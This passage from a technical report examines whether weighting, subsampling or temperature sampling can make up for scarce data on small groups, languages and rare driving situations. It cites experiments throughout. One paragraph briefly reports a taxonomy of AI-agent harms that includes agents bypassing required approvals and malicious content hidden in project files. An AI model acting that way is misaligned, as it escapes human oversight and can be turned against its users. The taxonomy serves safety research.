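The way they balanced the data may explain this. It equalised the number of men and women but strengthened the correlation between sex and disease. In the original data, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. In the balanced data, the figures were 31% and 54%, because most of the artificial women were healthy. A model trained on these data would learn that women are much less likely than men to be ill, and would tend to miss more of the women who are.

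## Can weighting replace missing data?

A developer with too few examples of a group can collect more or give the existing ones more weight in training. Weighting is much cheaper, but it adds no information about the group, and in some models it has surprisingly little effect.

### Why the effect of weights can fade

Suppose a model classifies each example as yes or no from two measurements, x₁ and x₂. It has two coefficients, c₁ and c₂, and outputs yes if c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ is above zero. In group B, the yes examples are at (1, 0) and the no examples are at (−1, 0). In group A, the yes examples are at (0, 1) and the no examples are at (0, −1). B has nine times as many examples as A.

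Any two positive coefficients get every training example right. Training doesn't stop there, though, because the usual loss for classification never quite reaches zero. Larger coefficients make the model more confident and lower the loss a little further. With a simple version of this loss, e^(−score), where the score is how far the model is on the right side of zero, the coefficients after training time t are:

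c₁ = ln(1 + 9t)

c₂ = ln(1 + kt)

Here k is the weight on each example from A. The table shows c₂ as a share of c₁ + c₂, which measures how much the model relies on the measurement that matters for A.

| Training time | k = 1 (no extra weight) | k = 9 (groups count equally) | k = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 50% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 50% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 46% | 50% | 53% |

Multiplying A's weight by nine never adds more than ln 9, or about 2.2, to c₂. Both coefficients keep growing, so this difference shrinks relative to them. Whatever the weights, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

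This happens only if some boundary separates all the yes examples from all the no examples. If they overlapped, the model would have to get some of them wrong, and the weights would influence which ones. An overparameterised model can fit all the examples, so it rarely has to get any wrong.

### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Soudry and colleagues proved this result for linear models. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) then tested whether something similar happens in realistic networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs.

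Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no clear difference. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. Changing the weights therefore seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point, although the 82% is slightly inflated because it comes from comparing majority votes of nine networks.

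A penalty on large parameter values restored some of the effect of weighting, which makes sense because the penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, another common form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't restore it.

In one test, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one animal, which made the networks more likely to classify images as the other. Giving the remaining images more weight didn't correct this.

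However, the effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so they may still get much of the benefit of weighting.

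In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain where this early benefit comes from. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

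In a simplified model, learning to tell rare classes apart takes about √R times as long as learning to tell common ones apart, where R is how many times larger the common classes are. If R is nine, it takes about three times as long. Weighting removes the delay, but the final model is the same with or without it.

### Discarding data instead of weighting it

If weighting doesn't work on a large model, a developer can still balance the groups by dropping examples of the common ones. This can work much better than weighting, even though it leaves less training data. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on CelebA, the dataset behind the blond-hair task, in which blond men are the smallest group.

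| Model | Method | Share of data used | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Reweighting | 100% | 25.6% |
| Large | Reweighting | 100% | Over 60% |
| Large | Dropping common examples | 3.4% | 15.1% |

The small model couldn't fit all the training data, so the weights still influenced which mistakes it made. The gap between 25.6% and 15.1% reflects a difference in model size as well as method. Comparing the two large models is fairer, and there the advantage of dropping data is far greater.

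Average error was about 11% for both the small reweighted model and the large model trained on 3.4% of the data. But average error generally falls with larger models and more data, so a developer who discards 96.6% of the data probably loses some average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs like those in Waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 900 of them and doesn't in the other 100. Suppose also that the bird is hard to make out in a fifth of all the photographs.

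- A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 100 exceptions.
- A model that relies on the bird has to memorise the 200 unclear photographs.

Training tends to favour the solution that needs less memorising, so a large model relies on the background and then fails on new exceptions. Giving the exceptions nine times the weight doesn't change how many photographs the model must memorise under either solution. Dropping 800 of the common photographs cuts that number to 40 if the model relies on the bird, but leaves it at 100 if it relies on the background.

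This explanation holds only if there is a misleading shortcut. In simulations, larger models stopped doing worse on the small groups when the researchers removed the shortcut or made the groups equal in size.

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) summarises another reason, which Chaudhuri and colleagues drew from the statistics of extreme values in 2023. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, and a larger class usually has more extreme examples. The highest of 900 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for 100 draws. A class with 900 examples therefore shifts the boundary about a third of a standard deviation towards a class with 100. Dropping 800 examples from the larger class removes this shift on average, but weighting does not, because the extreme examples stay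 where they are.

### How general the case for discarding is

In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied two groups that have similar inputs but follow different rules. They proved that dropping examples of the larger group improves predictions for the smaller one when the model is overparameterised. For models that can't fit all the data, they say weighting is better because it uses every example.

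They also found that larger models generally helped the small group or did it no harm, which seems to contradict the CelebA results. But their setting has no misleading shortcut like the background in the bird photographs. The result also depends on the mathematical model. When they first tried an ordinary linear model, making it larger could worsen predictions for the small group.

According to Maity and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers try simple subsampling and reweighting before anything more complicated. They saw no strong statistical evidence that newer robust optimisation methods did better. This supports starting with the simple methods, but it doesn't settle whether to subsample or reweight.

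### Weights and allocations together

Weighting and sampling can also work together. If a developer wants each group to have a certain influence on the estimate of a model's loss, many pairings of sample allocation and weight will achieve it. Rolf and colleagues prove that, among these pairings, the estimate has the lowest variance when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses.

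If losses are equally spread in both groups, it is best to weight every example equally and set each group's influence by how many examples are collected from it. Suppose the developer wants A and B to count equally. A dataset with 500 examples from each group needs no weights. If the dataset instead has 100 examples from one group and 900 from the other, weighting can correct the balance, but the resulting estimate is only about as precise as one from 360 examples split equally, a loss of almost two-thirds of the effective data.

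The proof covers estimating the loss of a fixed model, which is only part of training, so Rolf and colleagues also compared ordinary training with importance weighting at each mix of groups in their five datasets. On the image tasks, they included more examples of the under-represented group in each batch instead of changing the loss, and also tested group DRO.

Importance sampling and group DRO both helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and neither added much once the allocation across groups was good. On the two image tasks, group DRO reduced the groups' losses more than importance sampling did. It sometimes lowered the average loss too, for instance when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the skin-lesion data.

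Importance weighting had little effect on the course and income datasets, where the models were random forests, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. Weighting can partly make up for a bad allocation, but in these tests it helped less than starting with a good one.

### Fine-tuned pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by today's standards, and many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of training their own. They can also retrain only the network's last layer on separate data, which takes even less compute.

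In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining often improves worst-group accuracy. They first suspected that the last layer was approaching the maximum-margin boundary, but it hadn't reached it even after ten times the usual number of training steps. This fits the two-measurement example, where some effect of the weights remained after a million units of training. The theory correctly describes where training eventually leads, but developers may stop training long before then.

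The balance between groups in the retraining data mattered most. Retraining clearly helped only when this data was more balanced than the original training data, and less balanced data made results worse.

Weighting still caused problems when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. On CelebA, giving more weight to the rarer hair colour led to very poor worst-group accuracy. Dropping data had produced the best whole network, and retraining the last layer brought accuracy back to about the same level, so the cause seems to have been unstable training. On Waterbirds, however, dropping data was the method that could do serious damage. These tests balanced outcomes, such as blond and non-blond hair, not the groups themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about weighting groups.

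*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also studied fine-tuned models and found that larger ones often had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing outcomes. The gain was up to 12 points for models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points for those that didn't. Large models therefore aren't always worse for small groups.

Retraining the last layer is a case where weights should keep working, because the layer often has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg and colleagues worked out the weight on the rarer outcome that makes the error rates for both outcomes equal, assuming normally distributed features and a squared loss:

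weight = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here r is the number of common examples for each rare one, π is the share of rare examples, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. The usual weight is r, which is correct only when δ is close to zero.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples, 100 of them from patients with a disease. The usual weight for each of those 100 is 9, because the other examples outnumber them nine to one. With 50 features, the formula gives a weight of about 11.7, and with 100 features it gives 17. With 200 or more, no weight can equalise the errors, so the developer needs more examples or fewer features.

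In this setting, weighting works better than dropping data. Cutting the 900 healthy patients to 100 would leave only 200 examples to learn 100 coefficients from. The advice from the CelebA experiment therefore reverses when the model can't fit every training example.

Their experiments with images broadly supported the formula. Most of the last layer's features carried little information, so the researchers counted only the dimensions that captured 99% of the variation, three in one task and two in the other. With 20 examples for retraining, the larger weight did much better than the usual one. The formula was less exact than in the theory, partly because this way of counting dimensions is a rule of thumb.

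### Language models that see most text once

The argument about separable data doesn't apply directly to large language models. They train on much of their text only once, so they can't have memorised it beforehand, and their loss on ordinary text stays well above zero. Weights should therefore continue to influence what they learn.

Recent evidence supports this. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Seven-eighths of the text was general knowledge and one-eighth was mathematics. They kept this mix fixed and doubled the weight on mathematics after a warm-up period.

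| Test | Equal weights | Double weight on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 27.67% | 38.59% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 31.40% | 32.27% |

Doubling the weight also improved both scores when mathematics made up a quarter of the text. Even larger weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the knowledge score. The weights clearly still had an effect at the end of training.

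These results don't show that weights can replace missing data, because the model still saw 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. A language or dialect with little written text would give it far less to learn from. The paper also compares subjects such as mathematics rather than groups of people, reports mostly single runs, and warns against treating its results as evidence of greater fairness.

In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) study a case closer to the problem of small groups. They trained translation models on language pairs with very different amounts of data, including 40 million sentence pairs for English and French and 600,000 for English and Romanian. They compared giving the Romanian examples more weight with drawing them more often.

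Weighting examples and sampling them more often are equivalent if each update uses the whole dataset, but not with the usual small batches. In one experiment, the variance in the size of the updates was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with more frequent sampling. Weighting took longer but eventually reached the same loss on new text. However, sampling the same sentences more often risks overfitting them.

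Giving more weight to whatever has the highest loss may also be a mistake when training language models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which some tokens had a high loss throughout training. Giving those tokens large weights mostly added noise and made convergence harder.

The automatic method in *Beyond Data Schedule* gives less weight to subjects with high loss, because their updates tend to be noisier. With 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, it raised the GSM8K score from 29.72% to 46.78% and improved the other four scores. Group DRO would instead give more weight to groups with high loss, which helps little if their text is simply hard to predict.

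### An experiment that could settle it

A developer deciding whether to collect more data needs to know how many new examples would have the same effect as weighting the existing ones, but none of these studies measures this. Researchers could find out by starting with plenty of data from a real minority group, such as speakers of one dialect, and withholding most of it from training.

Researchers could train models on 100 , 1,000 or 10,000 examples from one subgroup and 100,000 from everyone else. At each size, they would compare ordinary training, weighting, more frequent sampling, group DRO and dropping common examples. They would then gradually add back the subgroup's withheld examples until ordinary training matched the best of the other methods. If weighting 1,000 examples worked as well as ordinary training on 1,500, weighting would have the same effect as adding 500 examples.

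The researchers would have to tune the length of training and the regularisation separately for each method, since both can determine whether weights have any effect. They would also need several random seeds and thousands of test examples from the group. They should run the experiment on a model fine-tuned over many passes through the data and on a language model trained in a single pass. If the main problem is that the effect of weights fades during training, weights should help much more in the single pass. If the main problem is too little information about the group, weights should help little in either case when the group has only 100 examples.

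## What common groups lose when rare ones are oversampled: evidence from languages

A training run processes a limited amount of data, so giving one group a larger share leaves less for the others. Multilingual models are useful for measuring this loss because developers set each language's share explicitly and can test each language separately. To raise a smaller language's share, they mostly repeat its existing data instead of collecting more. This is resampling, although developers usually call it upsampling.

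### Temperature sampling

The usual way to set the shares is temperature sampling. If language i has n_i words of text or hours of speech, its allocation is:

α_i = n_i^β / (n_1^β + n_2^β + …)

When β is 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the available data. When β is 0, every language gets the same share. (The name comes from papers that use a "temperature" T, which is 1/β.)

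Suppose one language makes up 1% of a dataset's text and another makes up 99%, and the developer trains a model on as many words as the dataset contains. The table shows how many times the model would be trained on each language's text.

| β | Rare language's share | Passes through its text | Passes through the common language's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9 | 0.92 |
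| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |

At β = 0.5, the rare language gets nine times as much training and the common one loses only 8%. The common language loses more when there are many smaller languages. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the shares of ten languages in a large web dataset, where English has 80.6% of the text. Applying the formula to those shares would cut English to about 44% at β = 0.5 and 27% at β = 0.3.

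*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists the values of β used for well-known multilingual models. β was 0.7 for mBERT, an early model, and 0.3 for XLM-R and mT5. The developers of mmBERT lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3 during training. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses 0.3, for up to 200 languages. Few developers would want β = 1 for a multilingual model. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) calculates that it would give English 94.3% of a mix meant for Southeast Asia.

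Even β = 1 doesn't sample languages in proportion to their speakers, because the amount of data in a language depends on who wrote or recorded it. The Indian speech data collected for *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) includes 691 hours of Urdu, which has 51 million first-language speakers, and 2,143 hours of Maithili, which has 14 million. To match each language's share of training data to its share of speakers, a developer would have to give Urdu more than Maithili, which no positive β would do.

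### Speech recognition in 1,600 languages

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (*Omnilingual ASR*, 2025) compared seven settings on a one-billion-parameter model to choose the system's training mix. They applied the sampling rule twice, with one β for the languages within each collection of recordings and another for the collections.

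The table gives character error rates, meaning the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct text. Low-resource languages have under 10 hours of training data and high-resource ones over 50. The last column is for MLS, a collection of recordings in languages that already had plenty of data.

| β for collections | β for languages | Low-resource | Medium | High-resource | MLS |
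|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.40 | 8.09 | 6.75 | 3.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 24.38 | 7.63 | 6.60 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23.79 | 8.37 | 6.50 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.42 | 8.08 | 6.54 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23.09 | 7.86 | 6.54 | 3.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23.23 | 8.70 | 6.80 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 21.14 | 6.12 | 6.28 | 3.86 |

The fairest way to test the language β is to hold the other β at 0.5. Lowering the language β from 0.75 to 0.25 then cuts the low-resource error rate by 0.7 points, raises the error rate on MLS by 0.12 points, and leaves the high-resource average almost unchanged. So the rare languages gain several times more than the common ones lose, at least in percentage points.

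Giving all collections and languages equal shares produces the best average results for all three groups of languages, including the high-resource one, but the error rate on MLS is about a fifth higher than with no upsampling. Keren and colleagues explain that the language averages depend largely on MMS-lab, a collection that covers over 1,000 languages but has a narrow range of audio. Equal shares suited MMS-lab but worsened results on collections with noisier and more varied speech. On Babel, one of these collections, the error rate was 27.55 with equal shares and 25.41 with β at 0.5 for collections and 0.25 for languages.

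Keren and colleagues chose that second setting for the final system. Its average error across six collections was the lowest of the seven settings, at 14.45, though equal shares reached 14.55. Their stronger reason was that relying too much on MMS-lab could make the model fragile. In another experiment, they tested two models on CV22, a collection neither had trained on. The model trained only on MMS-lab had an error rate of 43.35, even though MMS-lab included every language in the test. The model trained on all the other collections had a rate of 33.46. Balancing languages can therefore leave the training data unbalanced in its recording conditions.

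### How often a model can reuse the same text

Repeating a small language's text eventually stops helping. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this limit at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs. In the main experiments they restricted German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with English text that never ran out. If h is German's share of training, the number of passes through the German text is:

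r = h × D_total / D_target

D_total is the number of tokens in the whole training run, and D_target is the number of distinct German tokens. If h is too low, the model trains on too little German to learn it well. If h is too high, the model starts to memorise the German text and gets worse at predicting new German. When this began depended on the number of passes over the German text rather than on the share itself.

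The best number of passes grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Earlier research on repeating an entire dataset had led to a rule of thumb of about four passes. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the constant supply of new English text, which slows memorisation.

With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters but only 1.9% for one with 539 million. Each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German data. A fixed β would have given German the same share in both runs, which would be too little for the small model or too much for the large one.

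To predict the best share, they first estimate how much new text the repeated German is worth:

D_German = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If it were 10, two passes would be worth 1.95 times the original text, ten passes 6.9 times and twenty passes 9.5 times. No number of passes would be worth more than 11 times. The predicted loss on German is then:

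loss = E + A / ((1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_German)^k + c × h

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, A and k describe how the loss falls as data grows, τ is the value of a German token relative to an English one, and c is a small adjustment for German's share. After fitting these constants to past runs, a developer can try many values of h and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

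The predictions are useful but rough. Following them wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mix, while a formula that treated repeated text as new wasted 88%. For a larger German model than any used in the fitting, the waste was 58%. All the models had under a billion parameters, so the predictions may not hold for much larger ones.

### What English lost

These shares are the best for German alone. Sedova and colleagues also tested the models on seven benchmarks in both languages. The next table shows how average accuracy changed as the supply of German rose from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. The best share for German grew with the supply, which left less for English.

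| Parameters | German accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 million | 37.2% → 38.6% | 43.7% → 39.7% |
| 143 million | 37.3% → 39.7% | 44.9% → 42.6% |
| 192 million | 37.8% → 40.6% | 46.4% → 42.7% |
| 340 million | 38.2% → 41.8% | 48.9% → 47.0% |
| 539 million | 38.8% → 42.6% | 51.3% → 48.6% |

In the smallest model, English lost 4.0 points and German gained 1.4, while in the largest, English lost 2.7 and German gained 3.8. Someone who cared equally about both languages would accept the change in the two largest models but not in the smallest. The researchers tested each model at the point in training where its German loss was lowest, so English might have done better at another point.

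Adding languages to the training data can make a model worse at a common language, even when the amount of data in that language stays the same. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares two 750-million-parameter models trained on the same amount of English Wikipedia text. The one also trained on three other languages was worse at predicting English. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, and it may arise because the languages share the model's limited capacity.

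Larger models may avoid the "curse of multilinguality", in which performance in each language falls as more languages are added. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on 25 to 400 languages. Combining English with other languages didn't necessarily reduce performance in either, as long as each language had enough tokens, and there was no significant curse as the number of languages grew.

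The quality of the added text matters too. When the Gamayun team added Russian web text to English, the model kept improving in Russian. Extra Chinese text stopped helping Chinese beyond a certain point and did more damage to English, which the team attributed to the poor quality of the Chinese text. Repeating text like that would harm the common language somewhat and help the rare one very little.

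The team's own model covers 12 languages but was mainly for English and Russian. Temperature sampling improved the smaller languages but made English and Russian worse, so the team kept each language's share of the training data proportional to its available text. That was reasonable for this model but would be a poor choice for one meant to serve all 12 languages equally.

Changing the mix during training can also reduce the trade-off. A model that started with 37% English and later moved to about 70% caught up on English with a model that had over 70% throughout, and it stayed better at the other languages. Training for mmBERT did roughly the reverse, with β lowered as it went on, so there is no agreed order yet.

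### Do learned mixtures beat simple rules?

Temperature sampling uses only the size of each dataset, so it ignores how hard a language is to learn and how good its text is. Several methods try to learn a better mix. One of the best known is DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023 for sources of text such as Wikipedia and computer code. It applies group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss, but measures each group's loss against a reference model:

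1. The developer trains a small reference model on a fixed mix of the sources.
2. A second small model trains with weights that rise for each source on which its loss is higher than the reference model's.
3. The developer averages those weights over the training run and uses them as the shares for the full-size model.

Like Konti and colleagues' excess loss, this comparison avoids favouring a source just because its text is hard to predict.

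*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared DoReMi and four other methods of choosing a data mix with giving every source an equal share. It calls equal shares "stratified sampling", a term that has a different meaning in surveys. The tests used models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of text sources, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

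None of the five methods beat equal shares in all six tests. DoReMi beat them in three, but in another it raised perplexity from 41.6 to 48.5. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that these methods rest on reasonable assumptions about how shares generally relate to losses, but that the details are often wrong. DoReMi, for example, in effect assumes that training on one source improves predictions only for that source.

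The paper's own method, Aioli, measures these effects during training. It trains briefly on mixes dominated by one source and records how the loss on every source changes. Aioli beat equal shares in all six tests, but the average gain was small, at 0.27 points of perplexity, or around 1%.

Chen, Miao and colleagues are more positive about learned mixtures. They write that these usually beat simple rules, but that a mix learned for one model or dataset often works badly for another. In a more recent test, Cao, Liu and colleagues trained models with 243 million parameters on ten languages and added up the losses, counting each language equally.

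| Mix | English | Malay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 10.0% | 24.44 |
| Temperature sampling, β = 0.5 | 13.2% | 2.4% | 24.68 |
| Shares in Common Crawl, a web archive | 61.4% | 0.1% | 25.49 |
| Shares in FineWeb-2, a web dataset | 80.6% | 0.1% | 27.13 |
| Their method, ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 1.5% | 24.11 |

Four earlier methods that predict losses from the mix, including *ATLAS* (2025), did worse than equal shares, with totals from 24.75 to 25.54. ShapleyLaw beat equal shares by only 1.4%. Equal shares are therefore a strong default when every language counts equally. Both this test and the Aioli tests use an unweighted average across groups, which suits an equal mix. A developer who weighted languages by number of users could get a different ranking.

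Changing the measure changed the ranking. Cao, Liu and colleagues also looked for the mix of five languages with the best average accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. The mix selected using ShapleyLaw was 95.7% English, 4.0% Croatian, and 0.1% each German, French and Spanish. It scored 35.6%, compared with 35.5% for the very English-heavy FineWeb-2 shares and 34.3% for equal shares. The average could hide losses in the smaller languages, so it would be a poor reason to drop them.

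### Transfer between related languages

A rare language can also benefit from text in other languages. Cao, Liu and colleagues trained two models on three languages, with Chinese making up half of the text in both. The rest was 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese for one model, and 0.5% Spanish and 49.5% Japanese for the other. The model trained on more Japanese was much better at predicting Chinese. Japanese and Chinese belong to different language families, but they share a lot of vocabulary.

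ShapleyLaw includes this effect by giving each language an effective share:

Θ_j = p_1 × φ_1j + p_2 × φ_2j + …

Here p_i is language i's share of the training text, and φ_ij measures how much that text helps with language j, on a scale where the most helpful language scores 1. The scores come from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among players. A language's credit is the average drop in loss from adding it to every possible combination of the others.

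Suppose φ for Chinese is 1 for Chinese text, 0.6 for Japanese and 0.4 for Spanish. The effective share of Chinese is then 0.70 in the first model and 0.80 in the second, although both have the same amount of Chinese in their training data. Predicted loss falls as the effective share rises.

An earlier formula assumed that languages help each other only within a family. Cao, Liu and colleagues tested it by holding Chinese at 5% and varying Japanese and Spanish. The formula predicted that the loss on Chinese wouldn't change, so it explained none of the variation in that loss, while ShapleyLaw explained 93%. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* also found that English text helped languages from many families, and that using a main language from the same family didn't consistently work better.

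A developer who has run out of text in a rare language may therefore do better to add text in another language that helps the model learn it than to repeat the same text a thirtieth time. The evidence is weakest for the languages with the least text. When Cao, Liu and colleagues tested their formula on random mixes, they left out mixes in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable, and many languages have far less text than that.

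Similarity between languages can also be a problem, depending on the task. Hindi and Urdu share a colloquial form, so recordings of one might help a model transcribe the other. But a system that identifies which language someone is speaking can easily confuse them. Fernandes and Choudhary note that mistaking Urdu for Hindi is the most common error on VoxLingua107, a standard dataset for language identification.

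## Rare situations: road events and the conduct of AI assistants

A developer can count how much text a dataset has in each language and choose a share for each. This is much harder with rare situations, such as a vehicle stopped in the lane ahead or a task that an AI assistant can finish only by breaking a rule. Any user can run into them, so collecting more data from a particular group of people won't necessarily help.

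### Why a list of situations is never complete

The formulas for dividing up a training set require each group's prevalence, but a situation has no fixed prevalence. Blocked lanes are more common near roadworks, and a car that follows too closely faces more emergencies. An AI assistant encounters new situations whenever its developer connects it to new software.

Nobody can list all the situations in advance, either. If there were 1,000 kinds of unusual road event, each happening on one trip in 100,000, about 1% of trips would involve one. A random sample of 10,000 trips would include only about 95 of the kinds, so about nine in ten of the unusual events a car later met would be of a kind missing from its training data. Even a sample of 100,000 trips would miss about 370 kinds.

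*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, shows how quickly such a list goes out of date. It classifies the ways AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools) can cause harm. The researchers kept their three broad headings (where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm follows), but had to add categories under them for each new type of agent. For OpenClaw, which works across many applications, they added actions that bypass a required approval. For Codex, which writes software, they added malicious content hidden in a project's files.

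A model may not need examples of a rare situation, though, if what it learns from common ones carries over. Similarly, it needs little data from a small group that follows the same rule as everyone else.

### Removing stopped vehicles from the training data

Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023) at the engineering company Bosch trained a small neural network to drive through roundabouts by imitating a rule-based driver in a simple simulator (*Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*). The training data covered seven types of scenario, and the researchers tested what happened when they left one out.

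| Scenes left out of training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle to the roundabout | Same type of scene | 100% success | 98% success |
| Vehicle stopped in the lane | Same type of scene | 14% collisions | 70% collisions |
| Vehicle stopped in the lane | Random traffic with parked cars | 7% collisions | 11% collisions |

Following another vehicle usually requires only keeping a safe distance, which the network could learn from the other scenes. It apparently didn't learn from them to stop for a vehicle blocking the lane for no obvious reason. The increase in random traffic, from 7% to 11%, is less certain. In similar tests the researchers ran each scenario only 100 to 200 times, and with so few runs a difference of that size could be chance.

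Average performance would barely reveal the problem. If a vehicle blocked the lane on one trip in 1,000, leaving these scenes out of the training data would increase collisions with such vehicles fivefold, from 140 to 700 per million trips, but the overall collision rate would rise by less than 0.06 percentage points.

Stoll and colleagues also trained the same network on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. That version never completed the simulated roundabout test, while the version trained on their own data succeeded 95% of the time. The comparison favours their data, which came from the same simulator as the test, but it still shows that a large and varied dataset can lack what a particular situation requires.

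Some gaps in the simulation appeared only when the network drove a real car. It reacted to vehicles in a nearby car park because the simulation had no vehicles beside the road. Such vehicles are easy to leave out, since a driver can safely ignore them. The researchers then added standing vehicles beside the road and varied the size of the traffic. In a simulated high-speed test, a network trained without the roadside vehicles drove so slowly that it succeeded in only 2% of runs, while one trained with both changes always succeeded.

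### Random driving data and rare events

In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and rare driving data on Alpamayo R1, a much larger model with 10 billion parameters. They tested it on rare events in a simulator that redraws the camera images as the car moves. The table shows the results with real recordings from all the cameras.

| Extra training data | Collision rate | Probable count |
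|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 10 of 17 |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 11.1% | 2 of 18 |
| The same, plus rare events from NVIDIA's data | 0% | 0 of 18 |
| The same, plus rare events from Waymo's data | 5.6% | 1 of 18 |

The paper describes 53 test events with two runs of each, but its percentages fit 18 scenes rather than 53 events or 106 runs. The 18 scenes are eight complex intersections, six scenes with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two work zones. One intersection seems to be missing from the original model's result.

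The improvement from 11.1% to 0% is a difference of two collisions, which could easily be chance with so few scenes. A model that crashed in 15% of such scenes would still get through 18 of them without a collision about one time in twenty. The improvement from 58.8% to 11.1% is much too large to explain by chance.

The simulator's overall driving score followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.534 to 0.716 with the random data and to 0.764 with NVIDIA's rare events, so about four-fifths of the gain came from ordinary driving. This seems to be only weak support for proportional sampling, because the random data probably contained few events like those in the test, and the model may mostly have been adapting to the cameras and roads.

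Adding Waymo's rare events worsened the score for complex intersections from 0.743 to 0.691. Liu and colleagues think this is because Waymo's and NVIDIA's data contain different kinds of intersection. NVIDIA's data had 62 examples of a worker or police officer directing traffic, while Waymo's had none. NVIDIA's also had 671 examples of cones or closures that changed the route, compared with 52 in Waymo's. Eight test intersections are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is plausible. A label such as "complex intersection" covers many situations, so a developer can add data under that label without adding the situations that matter.

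OpenLongTail is mainly meant to make rare events cheaper to collect. Its software generates the side views that a driving model needs from a single front-camera video. When the researchers used generated side views of NVIDIA's rare events instead of the real recordings, the score was 0.748, and there were still no collisions. If this holds up in larger tests, developers could use ordinary dashcam videos instead of waiting for their own cars to encounter the same events.

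### When the extra data comes from crashes

Adding rare events can also make ordinary driving worse. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on a mix of ordinary driving and simulated collisions. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. They generated the collisions from written descriptions and kept only those that the car could have avoided, which left 1,902 of 53,510 scenes.

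A record of a crash doesn't show what the driver should have done, so a planner can't learn to avoid crashes by imitating it. Researchers instead simulated a fixed set of possible paths for each scene, scored them for safety, progress and comfort, and trained the planner to predict those scores.

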